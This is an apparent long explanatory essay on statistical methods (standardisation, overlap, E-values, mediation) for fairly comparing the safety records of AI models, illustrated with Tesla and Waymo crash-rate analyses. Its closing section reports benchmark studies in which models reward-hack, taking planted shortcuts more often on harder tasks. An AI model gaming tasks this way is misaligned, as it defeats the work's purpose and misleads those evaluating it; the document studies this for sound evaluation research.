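Analysts who compare hospitals often have too few deaths in each category of patient to calculate stable rates, so they can use indirect standardisation. They divide a hospital's actual number of deaths by the number expected if its patients had died at a reference rate, such as the national one.

With B's failure rates as the reference, A would be expected to fail 200 × 2% + 800 × 15% = 124 times. A failed 82 times, a ratio of 0.66, so it had about a third fewer failures than B would have had on the same work. The calculation requires A's case mix and total number of failures, but no breakdown of those failures by difficulty, so it suits a new model with a short record.

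The method is unreliable for ranking several models by their ratios. Suppose models D and E are equally safe, each failing on 2% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and the reference failure rates are 1% and 20%. D does 800 easy tasks and 200 hard ones. It fails 36 times against 48 expected, a ratio of 0.75. E does 200 easy tasks and 800 hard ones. It fails 84 times against 162 expected, a ratio of 0.52. E looks much safer only because it did more of the hard tasks, on which both models beat the reference. Each ratio is weighted by the model's own case mix, so differences in case mix still distort the ranking, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

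### Matching and regression

In matching, the evaluator pairs tasks given to A with similar tasks given to B and drops the unpaired ones. The example yields 200 easy pairs and 200 hard pairs. On average, A would fail on 22 of its 400 matched tasks and B on 34 of its 400, again 5.5% and 8.5%, but 1,200 of the 2,000 tasks are discarded. Matching also makes the paired tasks similar only in their recorded features.

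Regression fits an equation that predicts failure from both the model and the task's difficulty. For yes-or-no outcomes, the equation usually works with odds, which are failures divided by successes. B's odds of failure are 2.0 times A's on easy tasks and 1.6 times A's on hard ones. An equation that uses a single ratio for all tasks would estimate it at about 1.6, because most failures happen on hard tasks. Regression can handle many features at once, but it also produces estimates for combinations of model and task that never occurred.

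Real prompts are text, which doesn't divide neatly into a few strata. Frauen and colleagues recommend double machine learning for such data. One statistical model predicts which AI model a query goes to, another predicts the outcome, and the analyst estimates the AI model's effect on the outcome from what both predictions leave unexplained. This helps with complicated data, but it cannot correct for a confounder missing from the logs. They write that it is an open question whether the prompt and the logged context contain enough information.

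### Tasks that only one model attempts

All these methods require every model compared to have done some tasks in every stratum used, a condition called overlap. Suppose the company also has 500 extreme tasks and sends all of them to A, which fails on 150. B has no failure rate on extreme tasks, so its standardised rate over all 2,500 tasks is undefined.

A weighting formula can still return a failure rate for each model. Over all 2,500 tasks, A has 260 weighted failures (10.4%) and B has 170 (6.8%). The calculation treats B as if it had done the extreme tasks without failing, so A again looks more dangerous. *Causal Inference* shows that this bias arises whenever overlap fails, even if the evaluator has measured every confounder.

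One remedy is to compare the models only on the 2,000 tasks in the shared strata, where A fails on 5.5% and B on 8.5%, and make no claim about extreme tasks. Another is to calculate the best and worst cases for B. Its overall failure rate would be 6.8% if it failed on none of the 500 extreme tasks and 26.8% if it failed on all of them. A's rate of 10.4% falls within that range, so either model could have the lower overall rate. If there were fewer than 200 extreme tasks and A still failed on 30% of them, B would have more failures overall than A even if it failed on no extreme tasks.

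A router with a fixed cut-off removes overlap completely. In freeCodeCamp's tutorial *gen ai product experimentation with regression discontinuity design*, the router sends every query with a confidence score below 0.85 to a premium model and every query above it to a cheap one, so no score has records from both models. An analyst can compare queries just below the cut-off with those just above it, which are probably similar, but the result applies only to borderline queries. It provides little evidence about the hardest ones, where the choice of model may matter most.

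### Well-defined strata and well-defined models

The evaluator has to measure difficulty by something fixed before the model began the task. Many logs record the time a task took and the number of steps or retries, but a weak model can turn an easy task into a long one, so sorting tasks by these measures would sort them partly by the model's own behaviour. Even a measure taken beforehand leaves residual confounding if it is inaccurate.

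"Model A" also has to mean the same thing throughout. *Causal Inference* points out that a trial of heart transplants would specify the anaesthesia, surgical technique and aftercare, so that every patient received the same treatment. For an AI model, the equivalent details include the version, the operator's instructions, tools, permissions and filters. If A runs with strict filters at a bank and without them on a recipe website, its overall failure rate combines results from two treatments.

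The book describes a related problem with obesity. People can become obese in different ways, so "the effect of becoming obese" on heart attacks has no precise meaning. The effect of a low measured risk is poorly defined for the same reason. A developer could lower measured risk by training the model to refuse more requests, adding a filter or making the model less capable, and each change could affect failures in use differently. Replacing model A with model B is much better defined than "having a lower measured risk", so an evaluator should compare the models rather than their scores.

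### Counting only completed tasks

Leaving out tasks that a model never finished distorts the comparison when completion depends on both the model and the difficulty of the task, because completion is then a collider. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses such a setting, in which a provider assigns users to a standard or a reasoning model, and users may rephrase their request or give up if the model can't solve the task.

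Suppose a strong model and a weak one each receive the same 500 moderate tasks and 500 severe ones. Both leak private data on 5% of the moderate tasks and 20% of the severe ones, so they are equally safe, with 125 leaks each. The strong model completes every task, so its leak rate on completed tasks is 12.5%. The weak model completes 400 moderate tasks and 100 severe ones. If leaks are as common in completed tasks as in abandoned ones of the same difficulty, its completed tasks include 40 leaks, a rate of 8%. Judged on completed tasks alone, the strong model looks over 50% more likely to leak than the weak one, even though both received the same tasks.

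The remedy is to count every task a model started. This requires logs of abandoned tasks and someone to check them for harm. Frauen and colleagues describe a similar gap in human ratings, where annotators may be less likely to rate very long or difficult examples. A user who gives up on the weak model may also take the same task to the strong one, so the strong model's log can accumulate tasks that the weak model failed to complete.

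### Confounders that nobody recorded

Adjustment can correct only for what an evaluator has measured. The statistician Ronald Fisher raised this objection to the early evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, suggesting that some inherited trait might make people both inclined to smoke and prone to the disease. In 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* that the excess risk among smokers was too large for such a trait to explain.

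Their argument assumes that smoking is harmless and that some trait causes all the extra lung cancer among smokers, whose risk was about nine times that of non-smokers. The trait would explain the most if people without it never got the disease. Even then, it would have to be nine times as common among smokers to make their risk nine times as high. A weaker trait would have to be even more unevenly distributed. If more than one in nine non-smokers had the trait, it could not explain the difference, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have it. Fisher could not name any trait that came close. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, credits the paper with refuting Fisher's hypothesis and founding the study of how sensitive results are to hidden confounders.

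Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, made the argument more exact. Let *u* be the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common with one model than with the other, and let *v* be the largest ratio by which the confounder can raise the risk of failure. The confounder can then inflate the observed ratio by at most

*uv* ÷ (*u* + *v* − 1)

The formula holds for any number of hidden confounders of any kind. As *v* grows without limit, the result approaches *u*, which gives Cornfield's condition.

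In the example of A and B, hard tasks are four times as common in A's work as in B's, so *u* is 4. Difficulty raises A's failure rate tenfold and B's 7.5-fold, so *v* takes the larger value, 10. The limit is 40 ÷ 13, or about 3.1. Confounding of that strength could turn a true ratio as low as 0.58 into the crude ratio of 1.78. Standardising to an even mix gives a ratio of 5.5 ÷ 8.5, or 0.65, which is above 0.58 and therefore within the limit.

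An evaluator who has no figures for *u* and *v* can report the E-value. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) defines it as the smallest value that *u* and *v* would both need to reach for a hidden confounder to explain away the whole association. The formula, which Mathur and VanderWeele applied to overweight and mortality, is *r* + √(*r*(*r* − 1)), with ratios below 1 first replaced by their reciprocals. For the crude ratio of 1.78, the E-value is 2.96. A hidden factor could account for A's entire apparent disadvantage if it were 2.96 times as common in A's work and made failure 2.96 times as likely. If one association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

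The table shows the results for A and B alongside two of VanderWeele and Ding's medical examples. The last column gives the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1, which they also recommend reporting.

| Comparison | Ratio | E-value | E-value at the confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from respiratory infection, formula-fed against breastfed infants | 3.9 | 7.26 | 3.0 |
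| Childhood leukaemia, breastfed against other children | 0.80 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| A against B, crude | 1.78 | 2.96 | 1.8 |
| B against A, even mix | 1.55 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

An E-value of 2.96 has to be compared with plausible confounders; it is not a probability or a pass mark. Difficulty, with values of 4 and 10, easily exceeds it, so the crude comparison of A and B deserves little trust. The adjusted result is not very secure either. An unrecorded factor that was 1.3 times as common in B's work and raised the failure rate by a factor of 1.3 could make the difference statistically insignificant. Hostile users could plausibly be such a factor.

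The limit of the confidence interval can matter more than the estimate. *Secondhand smoke exposure and current tobacco and/or nicotine use among adolescents*, a weighted study of Kenya and Nigeria, found a ratio of 1.73 in Kenya, close to A's crude ratio, and an E-value of 2.86. But the confidence interval included 1, so the result was compatible with no effect even without hidden confounding.

VanderWeele and Ding add that a confounder as strong as the E-value could explain away a result but might not, because a rare confounder causes less bias. The E-value also does not account for selection bias or measurement error. It is based on ratios, so it does not measure how many extra failures to expect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses a different method for absolute differences.

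Frauen and colleagues consider adapting sensitivity analysis to language models largely an open problem. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) begins to address it by bounding how far a model's reweighted test results could be from its performance on different data when the analyst has omitted a variable, such as who wrote the texts. This bound is the product of five terms. Two can be calculated from the data: how poorly the measured features predict the model's errors, and how uneven the weights are. The other three describe the omitted variables, including how well they predict the model's errors and how much they differ between the test and the new setting. If either of these is zero, the bias is zero too. Because the terms are multiplied, hidden confounding can cause more error when poor overlap makes the weights uneven.

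### Negative controls

An E-value shows how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result, and a negative control can reveal whether one is present. The usual negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected confounder can. For example, older people who get a flu vaccine die less often than those who don't, even before the flu season starts. The vaccine cannot explain this difference, so the vaccinated group must have been healthier to begin with.

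For coding models, an evaluator could check how often a project's automatic tests were already failing before the model touched the code. Suppose they were failing in 30% of A's hard tasks and 20% of B's. Neither model can have caused those failures, so A's hard tasks were probably harder than B's. If so, the comparison of 10% with 15% understates A's advantage.

A negative control detects only confounders that influence it. Broken tests might reveal differences in code quality but little about hostile users, so equal rates of broken tests would not rule out every hidden confounder. The evaluator also has to be sure that the model could not have affected the control outcome. User complaints, for instance, would be a poor control if an earlier session with the same model could have prompted them.

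Another way to deal with a hidden confounder is to find something that changes which model handles a task for reasons unrelated to the task. Economists call this an instrumental variable. freeCodeCamp's *instrumental variables for llm routing in python* uses rate limits, which force a system to fall back on another model when the preferred one has reached its quota. The method estimates the effect only for queries that the limit diverts. It also fails if people send different kinds of tasks during busy periods, which seems likely for a tool they use at work.

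### When a good score brings harder work

So far difficulty has been a confounder, because each task was easy or hard before anyone chose a model for it. But A may receive hard tasks because it did well on a safety test. The good score then leads to harder tasks, which lead to failures. That makes difficulty a mediator between the score and the failures, so adjusting for it removes part of the score's effect. One could therefore argue that the unadjusted comparison, 8.2% against 4.6%, is the fair one.

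The disagreement is about whether the cause under study is giving a particular task to A or approving A. Giving A a task doesn't change how hard that task is, but approving A can change which tasks it receives. As with administrator rights in the earlier example, we cannot tell from the failure table alone which cause the evaluator is studying.

A chapter in the *Handbook of Epidemiology* (Didelez, 2025) discusses making such questions precise by describing the ideal experiment, or "target trial", that would answer them. One such experiment would randomly assign individual tasks to A or B and count the failures. Difficulty would be fixed before the assignment, and the adjusted rates of 5.5% and 8.5% estimate the result. Another would tell a randomly chosen group of companies that A had passed its safety test, let them use it as they liked, and count the failures afterwards. The announcement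 would partly determine the difficulty of A's work, so adjusting for difficulty would be a mistake.

Medical researchers sometimes report both kinds of effect. *Low birthweight in term singletons mediates the association between maternal smoking intensity…* reports a total odds ratio of 1.68 for newborns' admission to intensive care when their mothers kept smoking heavily. The odds ratio was 1.56 for the effect that did not pass through low birthweight and 1.08 for the effect that did, and the two multiply to roughly the total.

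The crude ratio for A and B can be split in the same way. If B had done A's work, its failure rate would have risen from 4.6% to 12.4%, a ratio of 2.70. Using A instead of B for that work lowers the rate to 8.2%, a ratio of 0.66. The product of these two ratios is the crude ratio of 1.78. In the smoking study both parts change the rate in the same direction, but here using A lowers the failure rate while the work it is given raises it by more.

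The argument for reporting the crude rate is that it measures the failures people actually experience. If approval reliably leads operators to trust a model with riskier work, the extra failures are a foreseeable result of approving it. A regulator who sees only the adjusted rate could keep approving models with low adjusted rates while accidents increase. The adjusted rate may also be calculated for a mix of tasks that nobody will ever give the model.

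Model A's crude failure rate alone does not show whether approval did harm, because that depends on what would have happened to the hard tasks otherwise. Suppose that, without approval, A would have had model B's mostly easy work and B would have had A's. A would have failed 28 times and B 124 times, for a total of 152 failures. Approval raises A's failure rate from 2.8% to 8.2% but reduces the total to 128. Now suppose instead that, without approval, nobody would have attempted 600 of A's hard tasks. Approval then adds 60 failures, which a regulator has to weigh against 540 successes. A's crude rate is 8.2% in both cases, so the regulator needs the total across all the work, including work that people or other models would have done.

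Supporters of the adjusted rate can argue that the crude rate changes whenever an operator changes its routing, even if the model stays the same. The crude rate also penalises a model that operators trust with difficult work. A developer judged by crude rates could improve its record by steering customers with such work elsewhere, much as a surgeon judged by raw death rates could turn away the sickest patients. For a company choosing between A and B for a fixed set of tasks, the crude comparison gives the wrong answer. In the earlier example, moving all the work to B raised the number of failures to 170.

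The adjusted rate, standardised to the work the model will do, should come first when choosing a model. The total number of failures with and without approval matters more when deciding whether to approve one. Splitting the effect into two parts, as in the smoking study, requires further assumptions, because anything that affects both the difficulty of the work and the chance of failure can bias the split. For example, if only desperate or hostile users give B hard tasks, comparing the models on hard tasks makes B look more dangerous than it is. If an evaluator publishes the number of tasks and failures for each model at each level of difficulty, readers can calculate both the crude and adjusted rates and substitute their own mix of work.

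## Crash records: automated vehicles compared with human drivers

Road safety researchers have published crash rates for automated vehicles alongside those of human drivers since at least 2015, so they have had longer than most people who study deployed AI to learn how such comparisons go wrong. The failure rate here is the number of crashes per mile, and the main confounders are where and when a vehicle drives. Freeways are easier than city streets because they have no junctions and few pedestrians. A system that drives mostly on freeways will therefore have a low crash rate even if it drives no better than a person.

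### Autopilot and the share of freeway miles

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. Starting in 2018, Tesla published quarterly crash rates for cars using Autopilot and for cars driven manually with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Between mid-2018 and early 2021, the Autopilot rate was 43% lower on average. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of that gap was due to differences in the roads the cars were driven on.

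Tesla's reports did not separate freeways from other roads, so Goodall took figures from two other studies. In the first, MIT researchers recorded the driving of 25 Teslas, much of it around Boston. Roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways, made up 93% of the Autopilot miles but 30% of the manual ones. The second, a national study of 3,500 drivers, found that cars crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

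In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without it. If *f* is a group's crash rate on freeways, its rate on other roads is 2.01*f*, and its overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by miles:

Autopilot: 0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9, so *f* = 22.3 and the rate on other roads is 44.9

Manual: 0.30*f* + 0.70 × 2.01*f* = 48.8, so *f* = 28.6 and the rate on other roads is 57.5

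Goodall then standardised both groups to the national mix of 28% freeway miles and 72% other miles:

Autopilot: 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

Manual: 0.28 × 28.6 + 0.72 × 57.5 = 49.4 (Goodall's table has 49.5, probably because of rounding)

After adjustment, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 51% to 22% in that quarter, and from 43% to 10% on average over all eleven quarters. The order reversed in two quarters of 2019, with adjusted rates of 49.4 for Autopilot against 46.3 for manual driving in the second quarter, and 52.6 against 48.3 in the fourth. Autopilot had looked better because it was used for easier driving, the reverse of what happened to Model A.

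The result depends heavily on the borrowed ratio of 2.01. If other roads were 2.3 times as dangerous as freeways, Autopilot's average advantage would disappear. The ratio also depends on which crashes are counted. Tesla counted those that set off an airbag or another active restraint. Goodall chose as the closest match a broader category that included any crash with at least $1,500 of damage. In the national study, crashes with an airbag deployment were 0.9 times as common per mile on other roads as on freeways. With that ratio, Autopilot's advantage would have been 47%, but the ratio is unreliable because it is based on only about nine airbag crashes.

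Goodall lists other assumptions: the road mix recorded around Boston in early 2018 holds for Tesla drivers across the country and in later years, every road with a 55 mph limit counts as a freeway, and two cars on the same type of road face the same risk, even if one is in heavy traffic. Some differences within a road type probably favour Autopilot. Drivers often switch it off to change lanes or leave the freeway, which are riskier moments, and some driving aids do not work in rain or snow.

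Goodall also adjusted for age. Drivers under 25 have the highest crash rate of any age group, and they make up 12% of licensed drivers in the United States but under 1% of Tesla owners. Reweighting Tesla's crash rates to match the national age mix raised them by about 11%. The increase is the same with and without Autopilot, so it does not affect that comparison. It would affect a comparison between Teslas and other cars, but Goodall could not make one because Tesla's threshold for counting a crash was unclear.

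According to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023), Tesla revised its past reports in January 2023 and merged all driving without Autopilot into one category. For the first quarter of 2021, the Autopilot rate became 21.6 and the rate without Autopilot became 101.6. The second figure is close to the old rate for cars with no active safety features, 102.2, which is odd because drivers usually leave those features on. The revision increased Autopilot's apparent reduction in crashes for that quarter from 51% to 79%, mostly because the comparison group had changed.

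### Tesla's newer figures by type of road

Tesla has since published enough data for readers to adjust for road type without using a ratio from another source. Tesla's *Article 39* sets out evidence for exempting a newer system, FSD (Supervised), from some European rules on driver assistance. FSD also works on city streets, and the driver must still supervise it. The table gives the 2025 rate of major collisions in North America, such as those that deploy an airbag. The manual group consists of Teslas with active safety features.

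| Type of road | FSD, per million miles | Manual, per million miles | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 63% | 46% |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 22% | 33% |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 4% | 11% |
| All roads | 0.200 | 0.507 | 100% | 100% |

The crude rate is 61% lower with FSD than in the manual group. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual group, its rate would have been 0.262, 48% lower than the manual group's. Road type therefore accounts for part of the gap, but a much smaller part than in Goodall's analysis of Autopilot. FSD has the lower rate on every type of road.

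These figures also cast doubt on the 10% advantage that remained for Autopilot. In the manual group, major collisions were about 3.5 times as common per mile off the highway as on it. If that ratio had applied between 2018 and 2021, Autopilot would have had a higher adjusted crash rate than manual driving. The comparison is rough because these figures come from newer cars and use a different definition of a highway.

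Tesla states that its fleet data do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving situation, and that these factors may affect when drivers choose to use FSD. It accepts that confounding may remain within each type of road and describes the results as associations, not causal estimates. It also reports tests on fixed routes in six European cities, sorted by weather and time of day. FSD passed more than 99% of them, but the pass rate does not measure how human drivers would have done on the same routes.

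The E-value for the remaining 48% gap is 3.3, so only a strong hidden confounder could explain it away. Late-night driving is too rare to do so alone. The driver's judgement is a stronger candidate, because a driver can take over whenever the road becomes confusing. Difficult situations then count as manual driving, including some that FSD created, although Tesla still attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within the five seconds before it.

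Koopman (2025) criticizes that five-second window in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a review of an earlier Tesla report from November 2025. Federal crash reporting uses 30 seconds, and a surprised driver can take much longer than five seconds to respond. Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, also suspects that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. People who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers or live near better roads. Because Tesla has much of its federal crash data withheld from the public, outsiders cannot check the analysis.

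Tesla advertised that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions. Koopman's simplest complaint is that the baseline was the average American car, which is more than 12 years old and lacks many safety features that new cars have. Tesla's report also implied that cars using FSD went 1.8 times as far between major collisions as Teslas with active safety features. Koopman concludes that we learn "nothing useful" about FSD's safety from the report, and that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

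The newer data deserve a milder verdict because they compare FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, on four types of road. But the FSD group includes only cars with the Hardware 4 onboard computer, while Tesla describes no such limit for the manual group. The objections about drivers, easy miles and the reporting window still apply. The data are good evidence that road type does not explain all of FSD's advantage, but they don't reliably show how much of it comes from the software.

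### City testing makes automated vehicles look worse

In a 2021 study that Goodall summarises, other vehicles rear-ended automated test vehicles at five times the rate for human-driven cars. Goodall attributed much of the difference to city driving. Developers did much of their testing in cities, where rear-end crashes are common, while the human drivers in the comparison drove all over the United States. Someone who overlooked this difference in location might conclude that automated vehicles brake in ways that surprise the people behind them.

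Many early studies compared automated vehicles with human drivers without fully accounting for differences in driving conditions. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 human benchmarks that researchers have calculated for judging automated vehicles. Five use police-reported crashes from the whole United States, combining all roads and vehicle types, including heavy trucks and motorcycles. Only one adjusts for time of day.

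National averages can mislead in either direction. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that the robotaxi company Waymo compared the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States. On all roads except freeways, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The national average is about three times the Boston rate and about a third of the Memphis rate. Compared with that average, the same robotaxi software could therefore look safe in Boston and dangerous in Memphis.

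### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so no driver can take over just before a crash. Comparing them with human drivers still requires an estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same journeys. Waymo's researchers start from police reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where the company operates. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) describes restricting both datasets to passenger vehicles on surface streets, because Waymo's service did not then use freeways.

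The comparison should also count crashes the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles' crashes over its own miles, so the per-driver rate is the right one to compare. For human drivers in the United States in 2022, Waymo gives 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash rate instead of the crashed-vehicle rate makes robotaxis look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to people, as they are.

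Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, while companies must report even minor contact. Waymo's researchers use a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, which raises the human injury rate by a factor of about 1.5. Without this correction, Waymo's current advantage in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is much less certain for crashes that only damage property. Scanlon and Kusano's team found estimates that 60% or 84% of these go unreported, and the second figure implies two and a half times as many human crashes as the first. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. It does not adjust the human rates of airbag deployments and serious injuries for underreporting, which probably makes people look somewhat safer than they are.

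Crash risk also varies within a city, so Waymo divides each city into areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the miles its own cars drive there. The benchmark is therefore an expected number of crashes, as in the hospital statistics.

This benchmark does not account for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. A newer Waymo study that Awan describes uses hourly traffic data. Between midnight and 4 a.m., people crash at two to five times their average rate on weekdays and up to six times at weekends. Those hours account for about 1.5% of human driving, but the overnight share of Waymo's driving is about four times as large as that of people's. The study estimates that over 127 million miles, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than people would have had at the same places and times. The hours between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. account for 189 of that difference.

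Adjusting for time of day should favour Waymo, since it drives more during the dangerous hours, but the published totals do not clearly show this. The study's 359 avoided crashes come to 2.8 per million miles, compared with 3.1 under Waymo's main benchmark, although the two cover different periods and may differ in other ways. In the study, Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate in every time window, so its advantage did not come from late-night driving.

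### Results in five cities

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment in any vehicle and 82% fewer with any reported injury. These counts include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. The table shows crashes with any reported injury.

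| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's highest injury rate, in Los Angeles, is less than half the lowest human rate, in Phoenix, so no division of miles among these five cities could make Waymo's rate look worse than the human rate. A hidden confounder would also have to be very strong to explain the overall gap. The E-value is about 10.7, compared with 3.3 for FSD on Tesla's 2025 data and about 1.4 for Autopilot's average advantage of 10%. Errors in counting crashes are a larger concern here.

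The percentages in the last column are a poor way to compare Waymo's performance across cities. Its reduction is larger in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its cars have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco. The reduction is larger only because human drivers crash much more often there, at least in the areas where Waymo drives. A company could therefore raise its percentage by expanding in cities where human drivers are more dangerous.

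Waymo also sorts its crashes by type, following Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted, a reduction of 48%. An older comparison made automated vehicles look five times worse than people in front-to-rear crashes, but it covered different vehicles and only those struck from behind, so the two results are not directly comparable. When the benchmark comes from the same streets, Waymo has fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than people. They remain its weakest category and account for about half of its injury crashes.

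### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation, published its own comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents in which no real crash had happened. Of 736 crashes involving various companies' automated vehicles, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% to the police, including 64 that involved Waymo cars without a driver.

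On this measure, Waymo crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same locations. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate of 82%, although the periods and methods differ. This agreement is the best evidence that Waymo's choices in building its benchmark did not create the result.

The results by city agree less well. IIHS found reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's figures, by contrast, show its largest reduction in San Francisco. IIHS's city figures include crashes without injuries, and Scanlon and Kusano's team warn that some police agencies in California report few or none of these to the state. Missing reports would make human drivers look safer than they are. This may explain part of the discrepancy,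 but Los Angeles is also in California, and IIHS's result there is much closer to Waymo's.

### Empty cars, slow streets and new vehicles

According to TechSpot, nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven with no passengers, so a low injury rate may partly reflect empty seats instead of good driving. Waymo's injury figures also count people outside its cars, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Outcomes that depend less on who is in the car are better evidence. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, as well as the 82% reduction in airbag deployments, and empty seats cannot account for differences that large.

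TechSpot also reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes at lower speeds injure fewer people. Whether to adjust for this depends on why Waymo's cars are on slow streets. If the company offers rides only in slow neighbourhoods, speed is a confounder, and the fair comparison is with people driving on those streets. If the software picks slow streets when a faster route is available, speed is a mediator, like the administrator rights in the earlier example, and the comparison should not adjust for it. Waymo's weighting by area accounts for differences between neighbourhoods but may miss differences between streets within them.

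Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and new cars have better safety equipment. Waymo replies that it wants to know what happens when its service replaces ordinary driving, which includes old cars and tired and drunk drivers. That comparison is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober person in a new car, which may matter more to someone choosing between a robotaxi and their own vehicle. For a closer comparison, Waymo points to a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compares liability claims against Waymo's cars with claims against people driving the latest models. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be another useful comparison group, but Waymo argues that public data on their crashes and mileage are too limited.

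According to Quartz (2026), analysts also caution that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. This limits where the result applies, though it does not bias the comparison on those roads. Waymo has no record on snowy rural roads, for example, so its cars cannot be compared with human drivers there. Fatal crashes are also still too rare for a direct comparison, even after 271 million miles.

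Waymo employees wrote both benchmark papers by Scanlon and colleagues, and the company gains from a favourable result. But its methods have been peer reviewed, and it publishes the crash identifiers and mileage that others need to repeat the calculations. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, as saying that the consistency between cities strengthens the conclusions, but a quotation chosen by the company is weak support. The IIHS study is much stronger support, though it also relied on Waymo's mileage figures.

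Federal rules require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles but not how far those vehicles drive. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise robotaxis that were serious enough to report to the police, and 10 involving Zoox robotaxis. Neither company published its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates or adjust them for place or time. Counts of AI incidents have the same limitation when a developer does not say how many tasks its model did or how hard they were.

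## Does difficulty cause unsafe behaviour, and can it be measured?

A crash researcher can look up how much more dangerous one type of road is than another, but the example of Models A and B assumed that failures are more common on hard tasks. This is true almost by definition for botched work. It is less obvious for unsafe behaviour such as cheating, because a model that cannot solve a problem can always report that it failed.

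Researchers can test whether difficulty causes unsafe behaviour by giving the same model easier and harder versions of a task. The experimenter sets the difficulty, so no router or user can distort the result by choosing which model gets which task. Most of these experiments measure reward hacking, in which a model scores well through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. The results may not apply to other unsafe behaviour, such as leaking private data.

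### Harder versions of the same task

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of text-based games with planted shortcuts and software that records whenever a model uses one. To test the effect of difficulty, the researchers made five versions of each of three one-player games. They reduced the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two, used three to seven discs in the Tower of Hanoi, and scrambled a sliding-tile puzzle with 5 to 50 random moves. Five models each played every version ten times, for a total of 750 games. In most combinations of model and game, the rate of reward hacking rose steadily with difficulty.

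With only ten games, the shortcut rate for any single model at a single level is very uncertain. If a model took a shortcut in five of the ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 81%. The evidence therefore comes from how often the same trend appeared.

The same researchers put pressure on the models, either by promising rewards for winning and punishment for losing or by threatening to replace the model if it lost. Neither made much difference, and the Claude and Gemini models took shortcuts slightly less often under pressure. Instructions to play fair lowered the rate in all five models, though not to zero.

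Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, ran a similar test on longer jobs, such as cleaning data and searching logs. Each job had a standard and a hard variant. The hard one had more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and stricter checks, but the available shortcuts were the same. All 13 models hacked more often on the hard variants. These are five of them:

| Model | Standard variant | Hard variant |
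|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

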